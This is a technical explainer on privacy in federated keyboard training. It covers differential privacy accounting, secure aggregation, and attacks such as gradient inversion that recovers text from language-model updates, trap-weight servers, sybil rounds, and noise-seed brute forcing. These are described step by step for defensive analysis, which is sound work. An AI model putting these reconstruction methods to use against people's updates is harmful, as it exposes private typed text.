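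Real training is more complicated, because each update depends on the model that came before it. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) reviews the proofs that protecting only the final model gives a smaller $\varepsilon$. The first covered a single pass over the data with a smooth, convex loss, shaped like a bowl with no separate valleys. Later proofs allowed many passes but required strong convexity, meaning the bowl curves upwards everywhere. Another covered linear losses. The neural networks in keyboards satisfy none of these assumptions.

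Annamalai also showed that no such proof can cover every loss function. He constructed a loss function that makes training perform the calculation an attacker would. At every step, it calculates how strongly the latest noisy result suggests that a person's data was present, and adds this to a running total stored in the model's parameters. The final model therefore reveals as much as all the earlier ones together.

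Nobody would train a keyboard model with that loss function, so a smaller bound for realistic networks may still be possible. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) points out that most organisations don't need to reveal the intermediate models. That is true of a company that trains on its own servers and publishes only the final model.

Federated training requires the server to send out intermediate models. In every round, 6,500 phones receive the latest one, and an attacker who controls a few hundred phones can collect many of them. Approved Google engineers can also access the model after each round, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023). A guarantee for the final model alone would not apply to what either group sees. An operator could still calculate such a guarantee against people who only download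 the finished keyboard, but it would have to state that limit and have a proof that applies to its model.

### Data uses that the total leaves out

Even a guarantee that covers every round usually covers only one training run. The people whose phones took part may have contributed in other ways.

Xu and colleagues left tuning out of their guarantee. They chose the learning rate and the clip norm using runs with only 500 phones per round. If those runs used the noise multiplier of 0.54 that they paired with 500 phones elsewhere, the protection was very weak. By the block count, a phone that took part once in a run of 1,024 rounds would have a $\rho$ of about 19, and an $\varepsilon$ of about 60 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$. The final keyboard model probably reveals very little about the data used in tuning, since it inherits only a couple of settings. But the phones in the tuning runs received the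 intermediate models, which would have had only that weak protection.

Operators can easily reduce the risk by tuning on similar public data, as Xu and colleagues recommend. They also found that the same learning rate and clip norm worked for many languages. An operator who reuses known settings has no tuning runs to add to the total privacy loss.

Choosing which model to release also uses private data, because the choice depends on tests run on what people typed on their phones. The Spanish model had reached the required next-word quality by round 1,240, but training continued to round 1,900 because a related feature, which suggests longer phrases, kept improving. The training guarantee covers all 1,900 rounds, so it holds whichever of those models Google picks, but it does not cover the data used in the tests.

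Later models are likely to matter more. A timer that limits Ana to three participations in one run does nothing to stop her phone from joining the next run, possibly with some of the same text. For Spanish in Spain, Google's published guarantees include three next-word models, with a $\rho$ of 0.81, 0.52 and 0.35, and two re-ranking models, with 0.89 and 0.20. If her phone took part in all five as often as the rules allowed, the total would be

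$$0.81 + 0.52 + 0.35 + 0.89 + 0.20 = 2.77,$$

or an $\varepsilon$ of about 18.7 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$. The highest of the five alone gives 9.9 by the same formula. Few phones would reach that worst case, and old text may have disappeared from the phone by the time of a later run. But a user who leaves the setting on for years has no published total to consult. The feature that suggests longer phrases adds nothing to the sum, because it reuses a next-word model without any further training.

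## Protecting updates on the network and on the server before noise is added

Until the server adds noise, other safeguards have to protect Ana's update. The model needs protection on its way to her phone too.

| Stage | What could go wrong | What protects Ana |
|---|---|---|
| The model travels to her phone | Someone swaps it for one that extracts more from her | Proof of the server's identity and a check for alterations |
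| Her phone trains on her text | Malware reads the text or the update | The phone's own security |
| The update travels to the server | Someone on the network reads it | Encryption that only the real server can undo |
| The server decrypts the update and adds it to the sum | An insider or intruder copies it | Access controls and short retention |
| The server adds noise to the sum | Someone predicts or recovers the noise | Secret, unpredictable random numbers |
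| The noisy model leaves the server | Someone studies it | Differential privacy |

*Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes data theft on the client, before the phone encrypts its update, from data theft on the server. A thief on Ana's phone gets only her data, while a thief on the server can reach everyone's.

### The connection in both directions

Federated systems normally encrypt their traffic, for example with HTTPS, the protocol that secures websites. This hides the update from the network and lets the phone detect changes to the model in transit. Both protections depend on the phone talking to the real server, which it checks using a certificate, a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular organisation.

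*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes how a compromised certificate authority, an organisation that issues certificates, gave the Iranian government a fraudulent certificate for Google. Iran could then spy on traffic to Google inside the country until the certificate was revoked. Someone in that position could read Ana's update, forward it unnoticed, and replace the model she receives.

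An operator can build the expected key into the app, so that a certificate from another authority isn't enough. It can also sign each round's model with a key that the download servers don't hold, so that someone who breaks into those servers can't swap the model. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) proposes, among other goals for future systems, that clients and servers verify each other's identity, ideally through independent certificate systems.

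### What encrypted traffic still shows

An uncompressed update to the 1.3-million-parameter keyboard model is about 5.2 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, so the upload is easy to spot even when encrypted.

In *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) measured how much such traffic reveals. They trained models on three devices over Wi-Fi and recorded only the size, direction and timing of the encrypted packets at the access point. From about five minutes of traffic, their classifier could tell convolutional networks, which usually process images, from recurrent ones, which process sequences. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was over 98% when those were the only two possibilities, and up to 91% when the traffic could also come from something else. The test was small, and it favoured the attacker because each device trained one model at a time and kept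 a fixed hardware address, which many phones now randomise.

The list of participants is more sensitive than the type of model, which is hardly secret when anyone can download the keyboard. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a network attacker can work out who took part in each round despite the encryption, and also joins as a client to receive every model. After each round, the attacker checks whether the model has improved on one chosen class of data and credits any improvement to everyone who took part. Averaging these credits over many rounds reveals which clients hold examples of that class. With 100 clients and 10 in each round, the attacker needs about 46 rounds to see every client at least once.

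Severi and colleagues used the ranking to decide whose traffic to block. On a text-classification task, blocking five clients cut accuracy on one class from 87% to 17%. The ranking is also a guess about what each person's data contains. Central DP limits how accurate that guess can be, because the attacker has only the noisy models and a list of who took part. This limit holds as long as the operator calculated $\varepsilon$ for an attacker who has that list, as Google did for Gboard.

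Their defence has the server pick helpful clients more often, which brought accuracy on that class up to 96%. An operator that adopts it can no longer use an $\varepsilon$ calculated for uniform random sampling.

Attackers can sometimes learn which clients were sampled even without watching the network. *Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning* (Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz, 2022) analyses training that picks clients at random and then picks examples from each client's data. When clients hold large datasets, the output alone may show with high confidence who took part. To hide participation from someone watching the network, phones that were not chosen would have to upload 5.2 megabytes of meaningless data at the same times as the others. It is usually easier to choose privacy accounting that doesn't require participation to be secret.

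### How an update gives data away

Take one neuron in a model's first layer, with output $y = w\cdot x + b$, where $x$ is a training example. If $g$ is the rate at which the error changes with $y$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = g\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = g .$$

For $x = (3, 0, 5)$ and $g = 0.2$, the phone would send $(0.6,\, 0,\, 1.0)$ for the weights and $0.2$ for the bias. Anyone who sees both gradients can recover $x$ by dividing the first by the second. Clipping doesn't prevent this, because it multiplies both gradients by the same factor.

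If the phone trains on several examples at once, the division gives a weighted mixture of them. Much of the research on reconstruction is about separating such mixtures or networks where no simple division works. The usual method is gradient matching, in which the attacker starts from random noise, calculates the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the noise until that gradient matches the real one. The attacker needs the model as well as the update, as *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) points out. In a keyboard system every participating phone receives the model, so someone who steals updates can get the model by joining.

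The leak that McMahan and colleagues pointed out in 2016, in which an update shows which words Ana has typed, requires no reconstruction and survives local training and clipping. Gboard's model stores 96 numbers for every word in its vocabulary and looks them up whenever that word appears as input. With the plain gradient steps that Xu and colleagues describe, the numbers for a word she never typed stay unchanged however many steps her phone takes, so their entries in the update are zero, and clipping leaves them at zero. The update doesn't directly give the order of her words.

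### Recovering text from language models

For transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, a passive attacker can often recover the order too. The attack in *DAGER* (2024) uses the gradient of the first attention layer. This gradient is a combination of the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words or parts of words, called tokens) of the text in the batch:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = X^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y},$$

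where each row of $X$ is the embedding of one token. If the batch has fewer tokens than an embedding has numbers, these combinations fill only a thin slice of the possible space. The embedding of a token that wasn't in the text almost never falls inside the slice. The attacker can therefore test every token in the vocabulary, keep those that fit, and use the second layer to assemble them into sentences one token at a time. The attack needs no knowledge of the client's data and no change to the model. Clipping the update rescales the gradient but leaves the slice where it is.

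*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) improved the results for long texts by generating candidate sentences, calculating each one's gradient, and looking for the small set of sentences whose gradients add up to the observed one. The table scores both attacks by how much of the original text they reproduce, with 100 as a perfect match. The scores in the last two rows also account for word order.

| Attack | Model | Text | Examples | Local steps | Score |
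|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGER | LLaMa-2, 7 billion parameters | Short film reviews | 128 | 1 | 99.7 |
| DAGER | GPT-2 | Short film reviews | 32 | 1 | 98.0 |
| DAGER | GPT-2 | Short film reviews | 64 | 1 | 2.8 |
| DAGER | GPT-2 | Short film reviews | 16 | 40 | 95.4 |
| DAGER, tested by Li and Li | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Long film reviews | 16 | 1 | 31.6 |
| SOMP | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Long film reviews | 16 | 1 | 76.4 |

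Larger models are easier targets here. GPT-2's embeddings have 768 numbers and LLaMa-2's have 4,096, so LLaMa-2 allows more tokens before the slice fills the whole space. The Reddit users in the 2017 experiment each had 1,600 tokens, which is too many for an exact attack on GPT-2 but well within the limit for LLaMa-2.

Repeated local steps gave little protection in these tests. The 40 steps in the table are ten passes over 16 reviews, four at a time. The score fell to 84.2 when the client took steps five times as large. Li and Li also recovered substantial information after several local steps, and some meaningful text from batches of 128 long reviews. Text is harder to recover from other kinds of model. With BERT, which reads text in both directions, DAGER's score fell to 37.1 even with only eight short reviews.

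Many organisations now fine-tune large models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The update is much smaller but can still reveal the training text. DAGER scored between 94 and 95 on LLaMa-2 with LoRA matrices of rank 256. *MineGrad* (2026) reports perfect or nearly perfect reconstruction from the gradients of 100 simulated users who fine-tuned BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, with matrices of rank 4.

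### Why many image attacks fail

Most of the evidence that these attacks are weak in practice comes from images. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed the attacks and tested leading ones under more realistic conditions. They measured the difference between the original and the reconstruction with a score that is zero for identical images, and judged anything above 0.1 unrecognisable. For four small images, standard gradient matching scored 0.019 after one local step, 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. An attack that used an image generator crossed the threshold at four steps. Extra steps make reconstruction harder because the server receives only the total change over all the steps, and each step moves that total further from the gradient the attacker wants to match.

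Du and colleagues also proved that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, at least one other batch produces exactly the same gradient. Two colour photographs of 512 by 512 pixels contain 1.57 million numbers, so the gradient of a model with 1.3 million parameters is not enough to determine them. This gives limited protection, because the other batch may look like static, and an attacker who knows what photographs look like can rule it out. Their experiments are more persuasive, because attacks worked well only on images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels, in batches of fewer than 30, and early in training. Even fairly good reconstructions lost private details, such as the time on a clock whose outline was still visible.

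The early-training result casts doubt on many published successes. *CENSOR* (2025) observes that most existing attacks have been evaluated only at the start of training, on models with random parameters. DAGER's text results don't have this weakness, since its score for 32 reviews fell only from 98.0 to 96.4 after two passes of fine-tuning.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, gave the attacker nearly every advantage. The client trained on a single image, and the attacker knew its label. They also found a way to get more out of an update. Many image models keep running averages of their internal signals, and clients may send these along with the gradient. By default, the new average is 90% the old value, which the server itself sent out, and 10% the client's own. The server can therefore calculate the client's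 value exactly:

$$\mu_{\text{client}} = 10\,\mu_{\text{new}} - 9\,\mu_{\text{old}} .$$

Even so, they got a partly recognisable picture from only one of five modern image classifiers, and nothing useful from three object detectors trained in the normal way. For one detector, moving from random noise straight towards the true image made the gradients match less well at 52% of the points they checked, so the attacker cannot use the match as a guide to the image. Small design choices mattered a great deal. The attack worked on one version of ResNet-18, an older network, and failed on another that performs the same operations in a different order.

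They limit their conclusions to image models and to attackers without an image generator trained on similar data. The more recent *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) shows why the second limit matters. It attacked image transformers fine-tuned with LoRA, using 16 small images per client and two to eight local steps. A generator-based attack that also used information about the image's layout kept improving as the client took more steps, while attacks without a generator did not.

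The failure of attacks on images offers little reassurance for a keyboard, because text attacks work differently and the list of typed words can be obtained without an attack. A hospital that shares updates from a modern scan model has more reason for optimism, but failed attacks don't set a limit on future ones in the way that $\varepsilon$ does. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that combine leakage from several rounds, so a stolen archive of one client's updates may reveal more than any single update.

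### Servers that alter the model

A malicious server can send out a model that keeps the examples apart, so it doesn't have to separate a mixture. *Robbing the Fed* (2021) adds a wide layer at the front of the model. Suppose one neuron in that layer responds to images with a brightness above 0.50 and a second to images above 0.51, and the rest of the model treats the two alike. If exactly one image in the batch falls between those values, subtracting the second neuron's gradient from the first's leaves only that image's contribution, and the division above recovers the image. With more neurons, the server can separate larger batches. The client trains as usual, with no change to the app's code.

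*When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2021) describes a method that changes the model's weights but not its structure, so that a neuron tends to respond to only one example in the batch. The server can send these "trap weights" to Ana for a single round while everyone else gets the normal model. The shared model keeps improving, so nobody sees a suspicious drop in quality.

Du and colleagues rank tampering as the least realistic assumption in this field because an unusual layer or a large change to the weights is easy to spot. *Hear No Evil* (2025) describes a lightweight detector that clients can run before training. The detector checks the model's parameters for statistical oddities and is meant to catch every known attack of this kind. The paper concludes that malicious servers are not a serious threat to practical systems that use such detection.

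Whether a detector protects a participant depends on who controls it. A hospital can install its own and refuse a suspicious model. On a phone, the company that runs the server usually writes the app too, so the detector protects Ana from an intruder or a rogue administrator but not from the company as a whole. An operator that relies on central DP already receives her full update, so it can read her list of words without altering anything.

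### Keeping raw updates briefly and out of reach

The server has to decrypt the updates before it can add them up. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) explains that in Google's system, short-lived programs hold the updates in memory and write nothing about a round to permanent storage until they have combined all of its updates. The system therefore keeps no log of individual updates that an attacker inside the data centre could steal.

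The Apple system described in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021) instead stores each device's results so that different teams can combine them in their own ways. It was built mainly to test and tune features, and its devices send back only a few numbers. The paper acknowledges that storing results gives attackers more to target, and says this concern is more pressing for federated learning, where devices send whole model updates.

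For central DP, the operator should go further than Google's 2019 design and add the noise before anything reaches a disk, because an exact sum has no privacy guarantee. The sum of 6,500 updates may reveal little about Ana, but if a round fails after three phones have reported, the partial sum is almost as revealing as a single update. Data held in memory can also end up on disk through crash reports, swap files and debugging tools, so the operator has to switch these off or keep them away from the programs that handle updates.

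Access rules have to account for collusion among employees. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, point out that two or three employees are generally enough to approve a change to a company's code. If those employees collude, they can misuse anything the server can do. An access log helps only if they cannot edit it. It should record who looked at what and when, without copying the updates. If the published $\varepsilon$ depends on keeping secret which phones were sampled, any log that lists them needs the same protection as the updates.

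### Random numbers and repeated releases

A short seed for the noise is dangerous even if the server picks it at random. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, so an attacker with two successive models can generate the noise for each one and compare it with the noisy sum for that round.

With Gboard's noise multiplier of 7, 1.3 million parameters and 6,500 phones, the noise vector's length is about 8,000 times the clip norm, while the true sum's is at most 6,500 times the clip norm. Noise generated from the right seed therefore has a correlation of roughly 0.8 or more with the observed sum, while noise from a wrong seed has a correlation of almost exactly zero. The attacker needs only a few thousand parameters to tell the right seed from a wrong one, so one graphics processor could try every seed. Subtracting the right seed's noise then leaves the exact sum. The server should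 use a cryptographic random number generator with a secret seed of at least 128 bits, and never reuse a seed in another round.

A crash can cause a subtler mistake. Suppose the server sends out a noisy model, fails before saving it, and then repeats the calculation. If it draws new noise for the same sum, anyone with both versions can average them and cancel part of the noise. For $k$ versions,

$$\rho = \frac{k}{2z^2}.$$

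At $z = 7$ and $\delta = 10^{-10}$, releasing one noisy sum gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.98, and releasing ten versions of it gives about 3.2. The operator has to count every version that leaves the server, including one sent only to a colleague for debugging.

Reusing the old noise is worse if the sum has changed. Imagine that Ana's update $\Delta$ arrives just after the server has released the sum $F$ with noise $Z$, and the server then publishes a corrected version with the same noise:

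$$(F + \Delta + Z) - (F + Z) = \Delta .$$

The subtraction reveals her complete update, however large the noise was. The safe procedure is to save the noisy result before sending it anywhere and to send that same result after a crash, since an identical copy adds no privacy loss.

Correlated noise makes recovery harder, because later rounds depend on noise from earlier ones. A server that loses the earlier noise has to start a new sequence, and Xu and colleagues note that these restarts complicate the privacy accounting.

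### Insiders, breaches and legal demands

Encryption in transit protects Ana's update from eavesdroppers on the network, but not from people with enough access to the server. Encrypting the server's disks doesn't stop those people either while the server is running, because it holds the keys.

The DP guarantee covers only the noisy models that the procedure outputs. Whatever the value of $\varepsilon$, it does not protect an update that an employee copies from the server's memory, a thief finds in a backup or an authority obtains with a court order.

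Regulators have treated raw updates as a privacy risk. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a shared model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection concluded that each provider's locally trained model might contain sensitive information that the other could reconstruct, and the project was not extended. The authorities have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that participants assess the specific risks.

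Keeping updates only briefly limits what a breach or a legal demand can reveal about past rounds. It protects future rounds less, because an intruder could start copying updates as they arrive, and a court might order the operator to keep them. Both can happen without tampering with the training, so even an honest-but-curious server is a risk. To protect Ana from this risk, the operator has to make sure the server never receives her individual update in readable form.

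## Hiding individual updates from the server with secure aggregation and client-side noise

With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the updates. Each phone hides its update by adding random numbers called masks. The phones agree on these in pairs, so that the masks cancel when the server adds up the masked updates.

### Masks that cancel

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe hold the numbers 5, 3 and 9. They calculate modulo 100, so 117 becomes 17 and −99 becomes 1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number from 0 to 99, called a mask. Ana and Ben choose 62, Ana and Chloe choose 27, and Ben and Chloe choose 81. One person in each pair adds the mask to their number, and the other subtracts it from theirs.

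| | Number | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | + 62 + 27 | 94 |
| Ben | 3 | − 62 + 81 | 22 |
| Chloe | 9 | − 27 − 81 | 1 |

The server adds 94, 22 and 1 to get 117, which is 17 modulo 100, the sum of 5, 3 and 9. It learns nothing about Ana's number from 94 alone, because the random masks were equally likely to turn any number from 0 to 99 into 94.

A real update needs a mask for every parameter. Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026), in *DISAGG*, describe how SecAgg, the first practical protocol, handles this. Each pair of phones agrees on a short secret seed, and both phones expand it into the same long list of random numbers. If $m_{ij}$ is the list that phones $i$ and $j$ share, phone $i$ sends

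$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{j>i} m_{ij} - \sum_{j<i} m_{ij} \pmod M .$$

Phones often lose their connection partway through. If Chloe drops out after the pairs have agreed their masks, the server gets 94 + 22 = 116, or 16, although Ana's and Ben's numbers add up to 8. So each phone splits its secrets into pieces beforehand and gives them to other phones. If enough of those phones are still connected, they can help the server work out the missing masks.

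This takes a lot of communication because a round with 6,500 phones has about 21 million pairs. A later version, SecAgg+, reduces this by having each phone share masks with only a small random group of neighbours.

### What the server still learns

The server can't see Ana's 5, but it sees the exact total, 17. If Ben and Chloe give it their numbers, it can subtract them from the total to get Ana's.

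The exact sum can also leak information without any collusion, because an update shows which words the phone's owner typed. If only one phone in the round has a certain surname on it, the sum contains that phone's entries for the surname almost unchanged. The server doesn't know whose phone it was, but the surname may be enough to guess. A model trained on exact sums can still memorise text, so the sum needs noise as well.

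### Rounding updates for central DP

Two Gboard models, for US English and for Spanish in Spain, combined secure aggregation with central DP. Masks work on whole numbers modulo $M$, whereas updates are lists of decimals, so each phone has to convert its update first:

1. The phone clips its update to the clip norm $S$ and multiplies it by a large number $s$, so that rounding loses little detail.
2. It applies a random rotation that all phones in the round share. This spreads the update evenly over its $d$ coordinates, so that none is likely to be larger than about $2sS\ln(d)/\sqrt d$. The server reverses the rotation after adding up the updates.
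3. It rounds each coordinate up or down at random. For example, 2.3 becomes 2 with a probability of 70% and 3 with a probability of 30%, so the errors tend to average out.
4. It takes the result modulo $M$, which is large enough that the sum over all phones should not wrap around, and adds the masks.

Rounding affects privacy because it can make an update longer than the clip norm. The phone therefore repeats step 3 until the length is below a fixed limit. After the server has divided by $s$ again, Xu and colleagues give that limit as

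$$S_{\text{inflated}}^2 = S^2 + \frac{d}{4s^2} + \sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)}\left(\frac{S}{s} + \frac{\sqrt d}{2s^2}\right).$$

Each attempt at rounding succeeds with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The production system used $\alpha = e^{-0.5}$, which makes the square root equal to 1 and gives each attempt at least a 39% chance of success. The privacy calculation then uses $S_{\text{inflated}}$ instead of $S$ as the sensitivity.

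The table applies the formula to example values of $s$, with 6,500 phones, a clip norm of 5 and a model with 2.4 million parameters, the smallest size that Xu and colleagues describe.

| $s$ | Inflated clip norm | Increase in $\rho$ if the noise stays the same | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.23 | 241% | 17 |
| 1,000 | 5.06 | 2.4% | 21 |
| 10,000 | 5.0007 | 0.03% | 24 |

A few extra bits per parameter therefore make the effect on privacy negligible. But if $s$ is small, an operator who ignores this effect could publish an $\varepsilon$ that is much too low.

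Wrap-around would be a much worse problem, because it could raise the sensitivity by as much as $dM$. The production phones did not enforce the per-coordinate limit that rules this out. Xu and colleagues calculate that the probability of a wrap-around was still below $2 \times 10^{-27}$, far smaller than the $\delta$ of $10^{-10}$ in their guarantees.

### The cost in speed

The two models were about as good as those trained without secure aggregation, but Xu and colleagues found training "notably slower". They also say that secure aggregation is hard to run with as many phones per round as a strong DP guarantee requires.

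In the Spanish models, hiding updates from the server may also have slightly weakened the privacy guarantee against everyone else. With the same 144-hour timer, phones waited at least 526 rounds between turns without secure aggregation and at least 349 with it. The maximum number of participations rose from three to four, and $\rho$ rose from 0.35 to 0.52. Slower training would reduce the number of rounds between turns, because fewer rounds fit into 144 hours, and so would using more phones per round.

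Newer protocols try to reduce the work. In OPA (one-shot private aggregation), each client sends a single message per round, and a small committee of clients helps the server remove the masks. Mehmood and colleagues propose DisAgg, which replaces masks with secret shares. Each client splits its update into shares, which reveal nothing unless someone collects enough of them, and sends one to each member of a committee. The members add up the shares they receive and send the totals to the server, which can reconstruct only the sum of the updates.

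In a simulation with 100,000 clients on 5G connections and updates of 100,000 numbers each, DisAgg was 4.6 times as fast as OPA. But its committee members have to download much more data than OPA's. Mehmood and colleagues calculate that with a million clients and a million parameters, each member would download over 12 gigabytes per round in the fastest configuration. At the 20 megabytes per second they assume, that takes ten minutes. With a larger committee, the download falls to about 269 megabytes and DisAgg is still at least three times as fast as OPA, whose committee members download only about 32 megabytes. Many phone owners would object even to downloading 269 megabytes.

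### Sharing the noise among the clients

In both Gboard models, the server had the exact sum and added the noise. With distributed DP, each phone adds its share of the noise before it masks its update, so the server never has a sum without noise.

If each of $n$ clients adds noise of variance $z^2S^2/n$, the total is only just enough. A curious client can subtract its own share from the published result, which leaves slightly too little. Boenisch and colleagues therefore give the variance for each client as

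$$\frac{z^2S^2}{n-1},$$

so the other $n-1$ clients supply enough noise between them. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy*, generalise this to $t$ colluding clients, which requires a variance of $z^2S^2/(n-t)$ from each. They reviewed 22 systems that combine cryptography with DP, and most of the federated ones that add noise during training make no allowance for collusion.

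The noise also has to consist of whole numbers. Unlike the sum of ordinary Gaussian variables, which is Gaussian, the sum of discrete Gaussian variables is not quite discrete Gaussian, and the mismatch grows as each client's share of the noise gets smaller. Capano and colleagues recommend Skellam noise, the difference between two Poisson variables, because sums of Skellam variables are again Skellam. With 10,000 clients that each add noise of standard deviation 0.5, the proven limit on the privacy loss is a million times larger for discrete Gaussian noise than for Skellam noise. With 16-bit numbers, Skellam noise matches the accuracy of ordinary Gaussian noise.

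### When the other clients add nothing

Distributed DP relies on the other clients to add their noise. Suppose Ana is one of 100 clients and the other 99 add none. The sum then contains only her share, which has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{zS}{\sqrt{99}} \approx 0.1\,zS ,$$

a tenth of what the guarantee assumes. Her $\rho$ for the round is 99 times as high. At $z = 7$ and $\delta = 10^{-10}$, $\varepsilon$ rises from about 0.98 to 10.7. With 6,500 clients it would rise to about 145, because each client's share gets smaller as the group grows.

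Such a failure is unlikely by chance, but the server usually decides who takes part. It could fill a round with fake clients it controls (sybils) and include only one real person. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* warned of this in 2019 and added that a server could instead favour phones an attacker had already compromised.

Boenisch and colleagues tested the idea on a system with both secure aggregation and distributed DP. Each round had 50 participants with 20 images each, and they replaced some of the participants with sybils. They counted how many of the target's images they could separate from all the others. The last column of the table follows from the formula for each client's noise.

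| Honest participants, including the target | Target's images that could be separated | Noise left, as a share of the promised standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 14% |
| 5 | 63% | 32% |
| 10 | 40% | 45% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 30 | 13% | 78% |
| 40 | 0% | 90% |
| 50 | 0% | 101% |

The 87% comes from the table of results. The paper's text gives 95% for the same case, which is roughly the figure it reports for another dataset, MNIST.

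These percentages count images that are no longer covered by other images but still contain the target's own noise. How recognisable the images are depends on the noise multiplier. Most of the paper's pictures use a multiplier of 0.1 with 100 participants. At that setting $\rho$ is 50 for a single round even if everyone is honest, which is a very weak privacy guarantee. A multiplier of 1 would leave ten times as much noise on a lone client's update. The pictures are therefore weak evidence of how much an attacker could recover from a system with a strong guarantee. The experiment does show that the protection from secure aggregation disappears as honest participants leave, and the loss of noise follows directly from the formula.

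The attack depends on the server's control over who takes part. Secure aggregation and distributed DP guarantee protection only if enough participants are honest, and Ana's phone has no way to check whether they are. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* notes that encryption delivers a message to whoever holds a certain key but doesn't show that the holder is trustworthy. Requiring every client to prove that it added the right amount of noise wouldn't help either, because the server knows what noise its own sybils added and can subtract it.

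Correlated noise, which Gboard uses to reduce the total noise, can make individual updates less private. According to *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), a malicious server that repeats a round with different sybils could work out the noise from earlier rounds and use it to recover past updates.

### How serious the threat is

Boenisch and colleagues stress that they have not broken the cryptography, and they acknowledge that sybils cost money. As evidence that the attack is realistic, they cite a Google research project that put 189 artificial devices into Gboard's training alongside real users. But surrounding one person with sybils in a round of 6,500 devices would take 6,499 of them. Simulated devices might cost less than real ones, particularly for an operator that decides which devices to admit.

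An honest-but-curious server does not choose participants in order to expose someone, so secure aggregation still protects Ana from it. An employee who reads the server's memory, a thief who copies its data, or a court that demands its stored records would find only masked updates and sums. For an operator worried mainly about a breach, this is a large improvement on central DP alone.

Distributed noise also stops one attack that defeats secure aggregation alone. The server sends different models to different clients so that every update except the target's is empty. The other clients belong to real users and follow the protocol, so they still add their noise and the target keeps the full guarantee.

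Boenisch and colleagues still conclude that people should take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise themselves. This is sound advice for someone who fears the server's operator, since a single malicious round can be enough to expose their data.

### Adding all the noise on the phone

With local DP, Ana's privacy doesn't depend on who else takes part. Capano and colleagues measured how much local DP reduces accuracy by training a small network with about 90,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. Each round used 100 of 1,000 clients, and $\delta$ was $10^{-5}$. Without DP, accuracy was 92.3%.

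| Who adds the noise | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 3$ | $\varepsilon = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added once, to the sum | 87.1% | 89.7% | 90.0% |
| Clients, allowing for 50 colluders | 80.0% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| Clients, allowing for 99 colluders | 15.2% | 47.5% | 72.7% |
| Clients, with local DP | 39.6% | 63.0% | 69.6% |

Allowing for 50 colluders doubles the variance of each client's noise but makes the model only two or three percentage points worse at $\varepsilon = 3$ and above. An operator can therefore plan for half the participants being dishonest. To protect a client whose 99 peers are all sybils, every client has to add the full amount of noise by itself, which makes the model about as bad as with local DP, or worse.

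*Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) combines secure aggregation with client-side noise. Each client adds enough noise for local DP, then splits the noisy update into secret shares for several intermediate servers. If all of those servers collude, they can recover only the noisy update. The design assumes that every server follows the protocol, and it cannot handle clients or servers that drop out.

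They report much higher accuracy than with local DP alone. The secret sharing cannot explain this, because their analysis gives both designs the same noise and the same $\varepsilon$. Local guarantees also weaken quickly during long training. In the same analysis, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 per round grows to about 24 after 1,000 rounds, even when the total is calculated with a tighter method than adding up the $\varepsilon$ of each round.

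### Taking the choice of participants away from the server

If the server couldn't choose the participants, it would need far more sybils. In *Lotto* (2024), each client draws a random number and takes part if the number falls within a certain range. The client also proves cryptographically that it drew the number honestly, and the other participants check the proof, so the server cannot make up a number in that range for a sybil. In *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022), the server selects clients at random, and others can verify the selection through a public blockchain.

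Suppose someone adds 189 sybils to a population of 4.21 million, the estimated number of Spanish phones in Gboard's training. A round that picks 6,500 phones at random would then contain 0.29 sybils on average. To control half of a typical round, the attacker would need as many sybils as there are real phones.

Random selection only helps if someone prevents the operator from registering millions of fake devices. Lotto relies on a public key infrastructure, a register that ties each key to a client. Boenisch and colleagues point out that the server itself may run the registration and can add fake devices before training starts. The phones available at any moment are also not a random sample of the population.

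DisAgg solves only part of this problem. It normally assumes the server chooses the committee honestly. For cases where the server might be malicious, Mehmood and colleagues propose choosing the committee with a public source of randomness. That protects the individual shares, but the server still invites the clients whose updates go into the sum. If all of those clients except Ana are sybils, the sum reveals her update even if the committee is honest.

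### Having several servers add the noise

Alternatively, several organisations can run servers that do not share their data. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) uses three. They hold the sum of the updates in secret-shared form, and each adds noise of variance $\tfrac12 z^2S^2$ before they reveal the result. The total variance is $1.5z^2S^2$, so if one server subtracts its own noise, the promised variance of $z^2S^2$ remains. The extra noise makes the standard deviation 22% higher than in central DP.

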